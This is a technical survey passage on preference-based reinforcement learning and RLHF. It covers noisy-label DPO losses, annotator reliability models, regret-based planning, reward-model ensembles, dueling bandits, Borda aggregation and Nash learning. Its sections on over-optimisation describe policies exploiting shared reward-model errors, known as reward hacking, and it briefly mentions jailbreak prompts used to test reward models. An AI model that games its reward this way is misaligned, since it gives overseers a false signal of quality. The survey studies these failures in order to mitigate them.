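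### Losses that expect wrong labels

Interest in noisy judges has returned over the past few years. In robotics, Lee, Smith and Abbeel, who developed PEBBLE, worked with Anca Dragan on B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. Its simulated teachers can give the wrong answer at a fixed rate, pay more attention to the end of a clip, or decline to compare two clips. This lets researchers test a method against several kinds of imperfect judge before recruiting people.

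For language models, much of the work changes the DPO loss. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists six such methods. One of them, cDPO, uses label smoothing, which replaces "A is better" with "A is better with probability 1 − ε", where ε is the estimated share of wrong labels:

(1 − ε) L(z) + ε L(−z).

With ε = 0.1, this loss is lowest at z ≈ 2.2, so training does not push the model to be more confident than that. But it only slightly reduces the effect of a badly wrong label. At z = −5, the magnitude of the slope is 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the plain loss.

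Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) L(z) − ε L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtraction cancels the effect of wrong labels on average. Suppose ε = 0.1 and people label the same pair many times. In 90% of cases the label is correct and the loss is [0.9 L(z) − 0.1 L(−z)] / 0.8. In the other 10%, z changes sign and the loss is [0.9 L(−z) − 0.1 L(z)] / 0.8. In the weighted average, the L(−z) terms cancel and L(z) remains, as if every label had been correct.

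The guarantee applies to the average, and a single wrong label does more damage than before, with a slope of 1.12 at z = −5. The method therefore suits a large dataset with a known error rate, and would be a poor choice for a robot that learns from fifteen answers. The correction also becomes unstable as ε approaches ½, where the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests values of ε between 0.05 and 0.2, which roughly match the error rates implied by the agreement figures.

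Both losses assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Other methods try to find the wrong labels, which is closer to the 2017 assumption. ROPO reduces the influence of uncertain examples and filters out those that look wrong. Pan and colleagues leave out a chosen share of the data, starting with examples whose labels don't fit those of similar answers. This can also remove correct labels that record an unusual but real preference.

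### Careful and careless judges

When many people label the data, an algorithm can estimate how reliable each person is. In the 2013 Crowd-BT model, each worker has a competence β. With probability β, the worker gives the answer that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and otherwise gives the reverse. A worker with β = ½ answers at random.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, put the competence inside the formula instead:

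P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz)).

Here a perfect worker has β = 1, a random one has β = 0, and one who deliberately gives wrong answers has β = −1. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards from everyone's answers, giving more weight to reliable workers, and estimating each worker's competence from how well their answers fit those rewards. It doesn't need test questions with known answers.

The two formulas treat careless slips differently. At a gap of 5, a worker with β = 0.9 errs about 10% of the time under Crowd-BT but only 1% of the time under the newer model. The newer model therefore has the same weakness as the plain Bradley–Terry formula when a generally good judge occasionally presses the wrong button.

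The benefit of modelling competence depends on how unreliable the workers are. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons, judging which of two faces looked older. The plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly and the method of Shejole and colleagues 79.2%, but the dataset's creators had already removed unreliable workers. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of texts, the method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%, and Crowd-BT did slightly better. When the researchers added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the workers, the plain model got much worse, while the models that included competence still performed well.

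Several groups have applied similar ideas to language models. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of 227 annotators and finds that most are highly reliable, but a persistent minority are much less so. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table of error probabilities for each annotator, which can also capture systematic bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring directly whether annotators contradict themselves over time or when the wording or order of a question changes, and giving less weight to those who do.

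*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that an annotator considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. Christiano's team made the same assumption in 2017 with η set to 0.9, but a company can now estimate η for each annotator. Doing so goes further than *Programming by Feedback*, which averaged over the judge's competence without learning it, but it needs far more answers per person than the Paris group could collect.

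### How much noise hurts

Reward models seem surprisingly tolerant of random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 84% to 76% when half of the training labels were random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons for training, of which 33.6% differed from the error-free answer. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, although the fit was slightly looser. But the simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the loss already assumed.

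Accuracy can hide some of the damage that wrong labels do to a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the effect of swapping up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Swapping 16% of them halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Accuracy was much less sensitive to the swaps. The plain loss should produce this pattern, since random errors shrink the gaps before they change the order. Smaller gaps still matter in RLHF because they weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

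The final policy may therefore suffer even if the reward model looks fine. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested a variant of DPO and found that as noise increased, the win rate of the model's answers fell while its accuracy at predicting preferences rose slightly. Robot control can be even more sensitive to errors. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that 10% wrong labels can significantly reduce performance. In its own tests, with error rates of up to 20%, some existing methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular datasets. The method it proposes was more stable, although some of the others did better when errors were few. Like Wilson's method, it favours behaviour that resembles the preferred examples.

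More labels can compensate for random errors. If each label is wrong with probability ε, it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure a preference equally well. At an error rate of 16%, that is about 2.2 times as many. A company with a large label budget can often collect the extra labels, which may be why the simple loss survived, but a farmer or doctor who answers only fifteen questions can't supply them.

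Extra labels don't help with mistakes that most judges share. If annotators consistently mistake a longer answer for a better one, a larger dataset only reinforces that error in the reward model. Most of these tests used random errors, so they probably underestimate the harm. Even random errors can produce such a bias. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped.

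## Optimising behaviour while the utility is still uncertain

Even if an algorithm accounts well for the judge's mistakes, several utility functions usually still fit the answers, and the agent has to act without knowing which is right. Suppose two such functions remain, and the agent can follow one of two policies.

| | Worth under utility 1 (probability 0.3) | Worth under utility 2 (probability 0.7) | Average |
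|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Policy B | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |

An agent that optimises only the most probable utility function, utility 2, chooses B. If it averages over both functions instead, it chooses A, because A is much better than B under utility 1 and only slightly worse under utility 2.

### Averaging over the posterior

The average is easy to calculate for two utility functions, but the weights of a real utility function can take infinitely many values. *Programming by Feedback* and *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) used Markov chain Monte Carlo to approximate the average. This technique makes a long series of random changes to the weights, accepting or rejecting each one so that it visits probable weights more often than improbable ones. The average over the visited weights then approximates the average over the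 posterior.

If the utility is a weighted sum of features, U(τ) = w · ψ(τ), the agent doesn't need to remember all those samples, because

E[w · ψ(τ)] = E[w] · ψ(τ).

The agent can average the weights over the posterior once and use the result as an ordinary reward function. Averaging does not make the agent more cautious, because two posteriors with the same average weights lead to the same policy, even if one is far more uncertain than the other.

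*Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016) instead used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that assumes similar inputs have similar utilities. Each answer therefore changes the estimate for similar behaviour, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the behaviour the judge has evaluated.

The robot arm had to hand a 1.5-litre bottle of water to someone who might be standing still or hurrying past. Seven numbers controlled the handover, including the stiffness of the arm and the firmness of the grip. After each attempt, the person either compared it with another attempt or rated it from 1 to 10, mostly using ratings for very good or very bad handovers. The robot made 40 handovers before it first updated its policy and ten more before each later update. Between updates, the Gaussian process estimated the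 utility of new settings without more handovers.

Over five repetitions of the whole process, the average estimated utility rose from 6.8 to about 8. The robot learned to let the bottle turn more freely with the person's hand, and to keep its grip until the person supported at least 80% of the weight, up from half. These are sensible changes, but the scores are the model's estimates and come from only a few people. Wirth and colleagues noted in their 2017 survey that it was unclear how many comparisons the robot had used or how close it came to the best possible policy. The policy update used only the expected utility, so the robot's measure of its uncertainty did not make it more careful.

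### Averaging against a single best fit

The 2016 paper by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann is a rare direct test of whether averaging helps. They compared three ways to choose the weights:

- the average of the posterior samples;
- the single most probable sample;
- a best fit from linear programming, which counts a violated preference twice as heavily as a satisfied one and keeps every weight between −1 and 1.

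A simulated judge made the comparisons without errors, usually one per round. In a small grid world, the linear fit worked best. On the bicycle problem, the average and the linear fit did about equally well, and both beat the most probable sample. On the pendulum, the most probable sample converged fastest and the average did worst. The average took 80 to 150 seconds of sampling per round, while the linear program took less than 0.1 seconds.

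The pendulum result is surprising because the utility function had 700 features and the judge answered only about 40 questions. The answers must have left most of the weights undetermined, which is when averaging ought to help. The cause may be sampling, since 100,000 samples may be too few to explore 700 dimensions. The researchers suggested something similar about the grid world, where solving a simpler problem exactly seemed to work better than solving the full one approximately. The experiments therefore don't rule out a benefit from exact averaging, but they give little reason to use approximate averaging. The judge's perfect consistency may also have favored the single best-fitting utility function, which wrong answers would affect more than they would affect an average.

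### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, wanted a guarantee that would hold whichever reward function turned out to be correct. They defined the regret of a policy under a reward function as the amount by which the best policy would have beaten it:

regret(π, r) = maxπ′ V(π′, r) − V(π, r),

where V(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward function r. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

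In the table above, policy A has a regret of 0 under utility 1 and 2 − 1 = 1 under utility 2. Policy B has a regret of 10 − 3 = 7 under utility 1 and 0 under utility 2. The largest regret is 1 for A and 7 for B, so the rule selects A. An agent can do slightly better by choosing A with probability 7/8 and B otherwise, which lowers the largest expected regret to 0.875.

Most earlier work on robust planning used maximin, which compares the worst values instead. These are 1 for A and 2 for B, so maximin selects B and gives up a possible gain of 7 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Regan and Boutilier considered this too conservative. However, minimax regret does not use probabilities. If utility 1 had a probability of only 0.1, B would have the higher average value, 2.1 to 1.9, but minimax regret would still select A.

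They tested the rule on random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards, each with an upper and a lower bound. The program asked whether a particular reward was above some value, which a person can answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. After fewer than 100 answers on average, the largest possible regret reached zero, which proves that the policy was optimal. The ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width, so an agent can be certain about what to do while knowing rather little about what its user wants.

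This certainty depends on correct answers, because a single mistake can exclude the true reward. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. The exact calculation was also feasible only for small problems, although an approximation was much faster. Later work tried to speed up the calculation by considering only policies that are best under some possible reward function, but there are usually too many of these for this to help much. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, also by Regan and Boutilier, then showed how to improve the approximation by adding and removing such policies while the program asks its questions.

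In 2017, Wirth and colleagues wrote that PbRL could not yet perform risk-averse optimisation, which limits how badly a policy can perform, for example by ruling out runs that damage the robot. Minimax regret would not have been enough, because it limits the loss from misjudging what the user wants but still compares policies by expected return. A policy with a high expected return can still, on rare occasions, end in disaster.

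### The drift penalty

RLHF for language models usually replaces the posterior with one reward model and the drift penalty that Ziegler's team used. Written as an average over the model's answers, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The early handover and pendulum experiments already limited policy drift, but they measured it from the previous policy, so many small updates could still take the policy far from where it started. The limit prevented abrupt changes and kept behaviour varied enough for informative comparisons. RLHF measures drift from a fixed reference point, because the penalty is meant to keep the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

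Under the best policy with this penalty, the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability p multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose β is 0.1, every sensible answer scores 0, and a nonsensical answer with an original probability of one in a million mistakenly scores 1. Training raises the probability of the nonsensical answer to about 2%, or to 99.8% if it scores 2. It becomes more likely than all the sensible answers combined once the error exceeds about β ln(1/p), which is 1.4 here. The penalty therefore works well against moderate errors about very unusual answers, but fails when the error is large enough.

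The penalty works less well for common answers. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are long and the reward model overrates long answers by only 0.3. With β = 0.1, the share of long answers grows to 95%. Raising β to 1 would keep it at 57%, but would suppress a real improvement of 0.3 just as much. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much evidence supports a reward estimate, so an unusual answer that resembles hundreds of labeled examples is penalized as much as an equally unusual one that resembles none.

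### Over-optimising a learned reward

Stiennon's team had already seen summaries get worse when they optimised too hard against a reward model. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the problem systematically, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the main result, which was that the scores of the ordinary reward model and the gold model diverged as training continued. In such cases the ordinary score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is especially severe when the reward model has had few comparisons to learn from, and that it gets worse as the policy's outputs become less like those in the comparisons.

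One response is to train several reward models and be pessimistic where they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues tried three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the lowest score is −1. The variance is 1.6, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 0.6.

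Hahami and colleagues showed that all three rules are versions of one formula,

r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over the reward models. The formula imagines an opponent who can make low scores more probable but pays a price, set by β, for departing from what the reward models report. If β is very large, the opponent can do nothing and r̃ is the mean. If β is close to 0, r̃ is the lowest score. In the example, β = 1 gives 0.43. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), the variance rule.

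Hahami and colleagues recommend this variance version as the default for small ensembles, with the same β as in the drift penalty. That seems risky when β is small. At β = 0.1, the value Ziegler's team used for news articles, the full formula gives −0.84 in the example, but the variance version gives −6.6, far below any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this excess, but they prefer the variance version because a few models give little information about the shape of the distribution. With five models, though, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much the choice matters in training.

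### Errors that reward models share

An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the error of each reward model has a shared part c and an individual part u. If these are independent, the error of the average over J models has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement between the models depends only on u, so penalising disagreement does not correct for c. If every model scores an answer 8, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every model overrates it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a human label or an exact check, can distinguish them.

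Afrin and Shihab measured this for real reward models and found that four of them were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.56 ≈ 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because another learned model supplied the "true" quality scores, and noise in those scores looks exactly like an error that the four models share.

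Their best test used school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and several rules chose among them using scores from five reward models. For 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
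| Lowest of five | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

The differences between these rules are too small to be reliable, so there is no sign that pessimism adds anything to a plain average. Using the whole ensemble instead of a single model raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all five models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. All the rules still missed most of the problems they could have got right.

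Choosing among 32 answers also optimises much less strongly than reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab proved that the expected overrating of the chosen answer, apart from any constant error for the prompt, is at most √(2v ln K), where v measures the spread of the average's errors and K is the number of answers. Searching 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises this limit by about 41%. The proof also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved throughout, which is doubtful for a model learning to exploit them.

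Afrin and Shihab report that, in experiments by Jacob Eisenstein and others, reward models made a better ensemble if they differed before they learned from preferences than if they diverged only afterwards. Even so, the models in those ensembles shared some errors, which the policies learned to exploit.

### Caution with one reward model

Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for cautious methods that need less. One option is a posterior over only the last layer of a reward model. Cercola and colleagues used such a posterior to choose questions, but its variance could also be used to lower the reward of answers whose reward is uncertain.

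Ono and colleagues need no posterior. Their training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt, and makes the answer more likely if the difference A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The worst mistake is therefore to get the sign wrong. They calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before the sign flipped:

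Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the reward model's internal description of the answer and h̄ is the average description for that prompt. They then multiply A by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers both score 0.5 above average. If the first is at distance 1 from the average description, its Δ is 0.5 and it keeps 80% of its influence. If the second is at distance 4, its Δ is 0.125 and it keeps 20%. An answer with Δ below ε even gets a negative weight, so the algorithm does the opposite of what the score suggests.

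In tests on Reddit summaries and general instructions, this method had the highest win rate in most settings. The comparison included an ensemble with a variance penalty. A gold reward model, not a person, again scored the answers. The method also accounts only for errors in the reward model's last layer, so it can't detect when the model fails to represent something important about an answer.

DPO has no separate reward model, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still applies the worst-case rule to it. The method uses several DPO policies, computes the reward each one implies for an answer, and keeps the lowest. Because the policies' implied rewards can have different zero points, it first subtracts each policy's average implied reward on other answers to the same prompt.

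*PIRA* (2025) describes uncertainty-based methods as often complex and hard to apply in practice, and proposes a simpler remedy. That difficulty is a plausible reason why developers still use a single reward model. The measured gains are probably too small to persuade many of them to run five models instead.

### Caution or another label?

Developers can also deal with an uncertain reward by asking the judge about the policy's latest answers. No experiment seems to compare this with keeping a posterior over the reward, given the same resources, but the two do different things. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 1, and an unfamiliar one is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3. A pessimistic agent chooses the familiar answer, as does one that averages, so both avoid the possible −3 but miss the possible 3. If a judge compares the two answers first, the agent can choose the better one, which is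 worth 3 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.

Fresh labels can also reveal errors that all the reward models share, as long as answers aren't chosen for labelling solely because the models disagree about them. If every model overrates a new kind of answer, selecting for disagreement will miss it. An ordinary sample of the policy's current answers will include it, and more often the more the policy exploits the error. For a chatbot, this makes regular labels on ordinary answers, perhaps combined with a few reward models that differ from the start, more useful than an elaborate posterior.

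In 2025, Johannes Ackermann and others proposed reweighting the old comparisons so that they better represent the current policy's answers. This compromise needs no new labels, but it can't supply information about answers unlike any that people have judged.

The case for keeping track of uncertainty about the utility is stronger when trying a behaviour can do harm. A person can read a bad answer and reject it, but a judge who watches a robot drop a glass, or a patient react badly to a high dose, gives the label too late to prevent the harm.

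## Preferences that do not fit on one scale

Methods that track uncertainty about a utility function still assume that a correct one exists. Giving every option a single score makes every pair comparable, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. It also rules out cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When many people supply the comparisons, it treats them all as reports about the same scale.

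### When neither option is better

The Marburg and Darmstadt researchers never accepted that every pair is comparable. They argued for qualitative feedback, and their rule for cancer treatments left some pairs incomparable. Recording such a pair as a tie would make the stronger claim that both options are equally good. Suppose treatment X has low toxicity but leaves a large tumour, treatment Y has high toxicity but leaves a small one, and a doctor can't choose between them. Treatment X′ is the same as X but slightly less toxic. The doctor prefers X′ to X, but probably still can't choose between X′ and Y. Recording both undecided pairs as ties would give all three treatments the same score, which contradicts the doctor's preference for X′ over X.

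Preferences with gaps like this form a partial order rather than a total order, which ranks every option against every other. Busa-Fekete's team counted an incomparable pair as half a win for each side. This works fairly well in a race between policies, because the algorithm records each pair separately and does not infer that X′ must beat Y. A utility function fitted to the same half wins does imply that. Christiano's team let people answer "can't tell" but discarded those answers, so their reward model still ranked pairs that people had declined to rank.

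In 2017, Wirth and colleagues noted that no utility-based method in their survey could return a set of Pareto-optimal policies, each of which could improve on one measure only by getting worse on another. They suggested learning a multidimensional utility, and named the total-order assumption as one of the limits that kept PbRL from being applied to problems with several objectives.

### Where cycles come from

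Preferences between policies can form a cycle even if the judge ranks every outcome consistently. Suppose three policies each produce one of three results with equal probability, and the judge prefers higher numbers. Policy P yields 2, 4 or 9, policy Q yields 1, 6 or 8, and policy R yields 3, 5 or 7. P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each in five of the nine possible pairings. If these numbers are the judge's utilities, an agent that knew them would be indifferent between the policies, because all three average 5. The cycle is a problem only for an agent that knows how the judge ranks the results but not their utilities.

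A group's preferences can also form a cycle even when each member is consistent. If three judges rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. It is less clear whether a single person's preferences form real cycles, and psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1960s.

### Dueling bandits

Computer scientists studied these questions most thoroughly in work on search engines. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options ("arms") and learns from the payoffs. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) replaced the payoffs with comparisons. A search engine can mix results from two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results get more clicks. Wirth and colleagues point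 out that PbRL becomes a dueling bandit problem if each policy is an arm, and the Marburg race is an example.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, introduced the first version of the problem for a fixed set of K arms. It assumed a total order of the arms and two further rules. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. One rule requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two figures. The other adds the two margins over 50% and so allows at most 80%. The Bradley–Terry model obeys both rules. With these rules, the algorithm needs fewer comparisons, because it can keep one leading arm, compare it with the remaining arms in turn, and replace it as soon as another arm is clearly better.

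Later researchers dropped the assumption of a total order but often still assumed a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, using simulated clicks on 136 ways of ranking search results. The chance that a random subset of these rankers contained a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subset grew. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) warned in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* that an algorithm that waits for such a winner may never reach a decision if none exists.

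### Four kinds of winner

Suppose three judges rank three answers A, B, C, and two judges rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count instead gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2, so B wins. Dividing an answer's score by ten gives the chance that a random judge prefers it to a random rival, which is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

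If two more judges rank the answers C, A, B, the majority preferences form a cycle, because A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3.

| Winner | Definition | Five judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every rival | A | None |
| Copeland | Beats the most rivals | A | Three-way tie |
| Borda | Has the best average chance against a random rival | B | A |
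| Von Neumann | A random mixture that no rival beats more than half the time | Always A | A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7 |

Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner to dueling bandits. It treats the choice as a game in which two players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer gets more votes gains the margin while the other loses the same amount. The von Neumann winner is a mixed strategy, meaning that it picks answers at random with set probabilities, and it does at least as well as any opponent on average. Every such game has one. In the seven-judge example, it picks C 3/7 of the time and B 1/7 of the time. Against an opponent who always plays A, C wins by one vote and B loses by three, so the gains and losses cancel out.

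The five-judge example has no obvious right answer. Most judges put A first, but two of the five put it last, and nobody puts B last. The Borda count favors compromise, but its result depends on which other answers are available. Without C, A would win by 3 to 2. Adding exact copies can also change the result. If we add three copies of B, and judges choose between copies at random, B's average falls from 0.7 to 0.58, below A's 0.6. Dudík and colleagues considered this sensitivity to copies a serious flaw of the Borda and Copeland rules. It seems especially relevant to language models, which often write several nearly identical answers.

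Zoghi and colleagues showed how to find a Copeland winner efficiently. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the chance that each arm beats each of the others. It picks an arm that might be the winner and compares it with the opponent most likely to show that it isn't. They assumed that no two arms tie exactly, which is reasonable for complicated search engines. As late as 2023, *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* found only one earlier study of dueling bandits that allowed ties.

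### What a reward model learns from mixed judges

RLHF usually trains the reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons without identifying who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which can also include the judge's mood or the instructions for a particular comparison. They proved that when context is hidden, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count.

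The reason is fairly simple. Let p(a, b) be the share of judges who prefer a to b, and u(a) the learned score. At the best fit,

Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))),

where both sums run over all the options. The left side is the Borda count of a, up to a constant factor. The right side is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. In the five-judge example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, although 60% of the judges prefer A. Reinforcement learning magnifies the mistake. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, B becomes about 21 times as likely as A if the two start out equally likely.

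The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give any option any score. Real datasets cover the pairs less evenly. If people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, A gets the higher score. A developer who collects comparisons from a newer model, which writes C less often, could therefore reverse the ranking without anyone changing their mind.

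The Borda count is harmless if differences between judges resemble ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if each option's utilities vary independently around their average, with the same distribution for every option, the learned order matches the order of average utility. The Borda count can fail when a few people care much more than others. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The average effect is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, but the chatbot learns to leave the grant out because 80% of the comparisons favour answers that don't mention it.

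Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average utility, so a better algorithm can't fully solve this with the same data. If the grant were worth 2 to each low-income student instead of 10, the votes would be the same, but the average effect would be −0.4.

The Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If the three judges who favour A claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B would drop from 7 points to 4, and A would win with 6. A paid annotator seems very unlikely to do this with two unfamiliar answers, but an organised group of users voting on a chatbot's answers might.

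### Showing the disagreement

Siththaranjan's group tried training a reward model to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model receives only the answers, not the standard used to judge them. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful answer got the higher score.

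| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average utility | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% of utility | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring an answer by the bottom of its distribution resembles using pessimistic ensembles to guard against over-optimisation. Disagreement within an ensemble should shrink as labels accumulate, but a conflict between two standards will remain however many labels there are. The result is encouraging, although the researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Developers who know which standard applied to each label can also train two reward models, one for each standard.

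### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, gave up the single score and looked for the von Neumann winner of a language model's possible answers. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The method works as follows:

1. A preference model reads a prompt and two answers together and learns to predict the share of people who would prefer the first.
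2. The language model writes an answer, and an opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model.
3. The predicted preference for the first answer serves as its reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model, and the process returns to step 2.

The preference model can represent cycles. In principle, its prediction for A against B also doesn't depend on how often C appeared in the data, so it avoids the reversal in the five-judge example.

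"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" describes an experiment in which models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger language model as the judge. The best version, which trained against an opponent close to the current model, beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. A version that trained only against itself won 49% of the time, and one that trained only against the starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues say the test doesn't show that Nash learning is better, because the two approaches relied on different learned models of quality and nobody had tuned the settings carefully.

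They also argue that a Nash policy reflects the diversity of human preferences better than one that always gives the highest-scoring answer. This is true in some cycles, but the policy doesn't give answers in proportion to how many judges rank them first. In the seven-judge example, two judges put B first and two put C first, yet the policy gives C three times as often as B. Without a cycle, the policy may give only one answer. In the five-judge example, a majority prefers A, which doesn't mention the Pell Grant, so the policy always gives A.

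### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplified the game to one agent playing against itself. This works because if A beats B by some margin, B loses to A by the same margin, so both players face the same problem. The agent produces several runs, and each run's reward is the share of the others it beats. A run that beats six of nine others gets about 0.67. The algorithm, which needs no reward model, divides this reward equally among the run's steps and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

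This closely resembles the Marburg race, which also counted how often runs won but used the wins to select whole policies instead of rewarding individual runs. Swamy's team tested it on simulated robots and small choice problems, always with a simulated judge. When three groups of judges formed a cycle, self-play found almost exactly the right mixture, while a policy trained on a reward model settled on a single option even though the reward model kept learning from new comparisons. With a judge that had one consistent goal, self-play did about as well as the reward model or better. But when the researchers reversed some answers at random, the reward model did noticeably better on some tasks, because fitting one function to many answers averages out the errors.

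Self-play also requires many comparisons. In these experiments, each new run was compared with 10 to 100 earlier ones, so a person willing to make 100 comparisons could judge at most ten new runs. The method is practical only if a program or another model makes the comparisons.

These researchers knew the earlier literature. Munos and colleagues cite the early work from Paris, Marburg, Darmstadt and Oregon, and Swamy and colleagues cite *APRIL* and the 2017 survey. They took the idea of a winner mainly from dueling bandits, a field the Marburg researchers had helped to develop. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier also co-wrote the field's main survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021). Kaufmann and colleagues describe the Nash approach as a new direction for RLHF theory, which had mostly used formulas that rule out cycles.

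### More than one number per answer

A preference model that takes two answers together as input may change its prediction when their order changes. It also needs 120 predictions to compare every pair among 16 answers, whereas scoring each answer separately takes only 16. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids most of this work by giving each answer a list of numbers and using a fixed formula to calculate the preference between any two answers from their lists.

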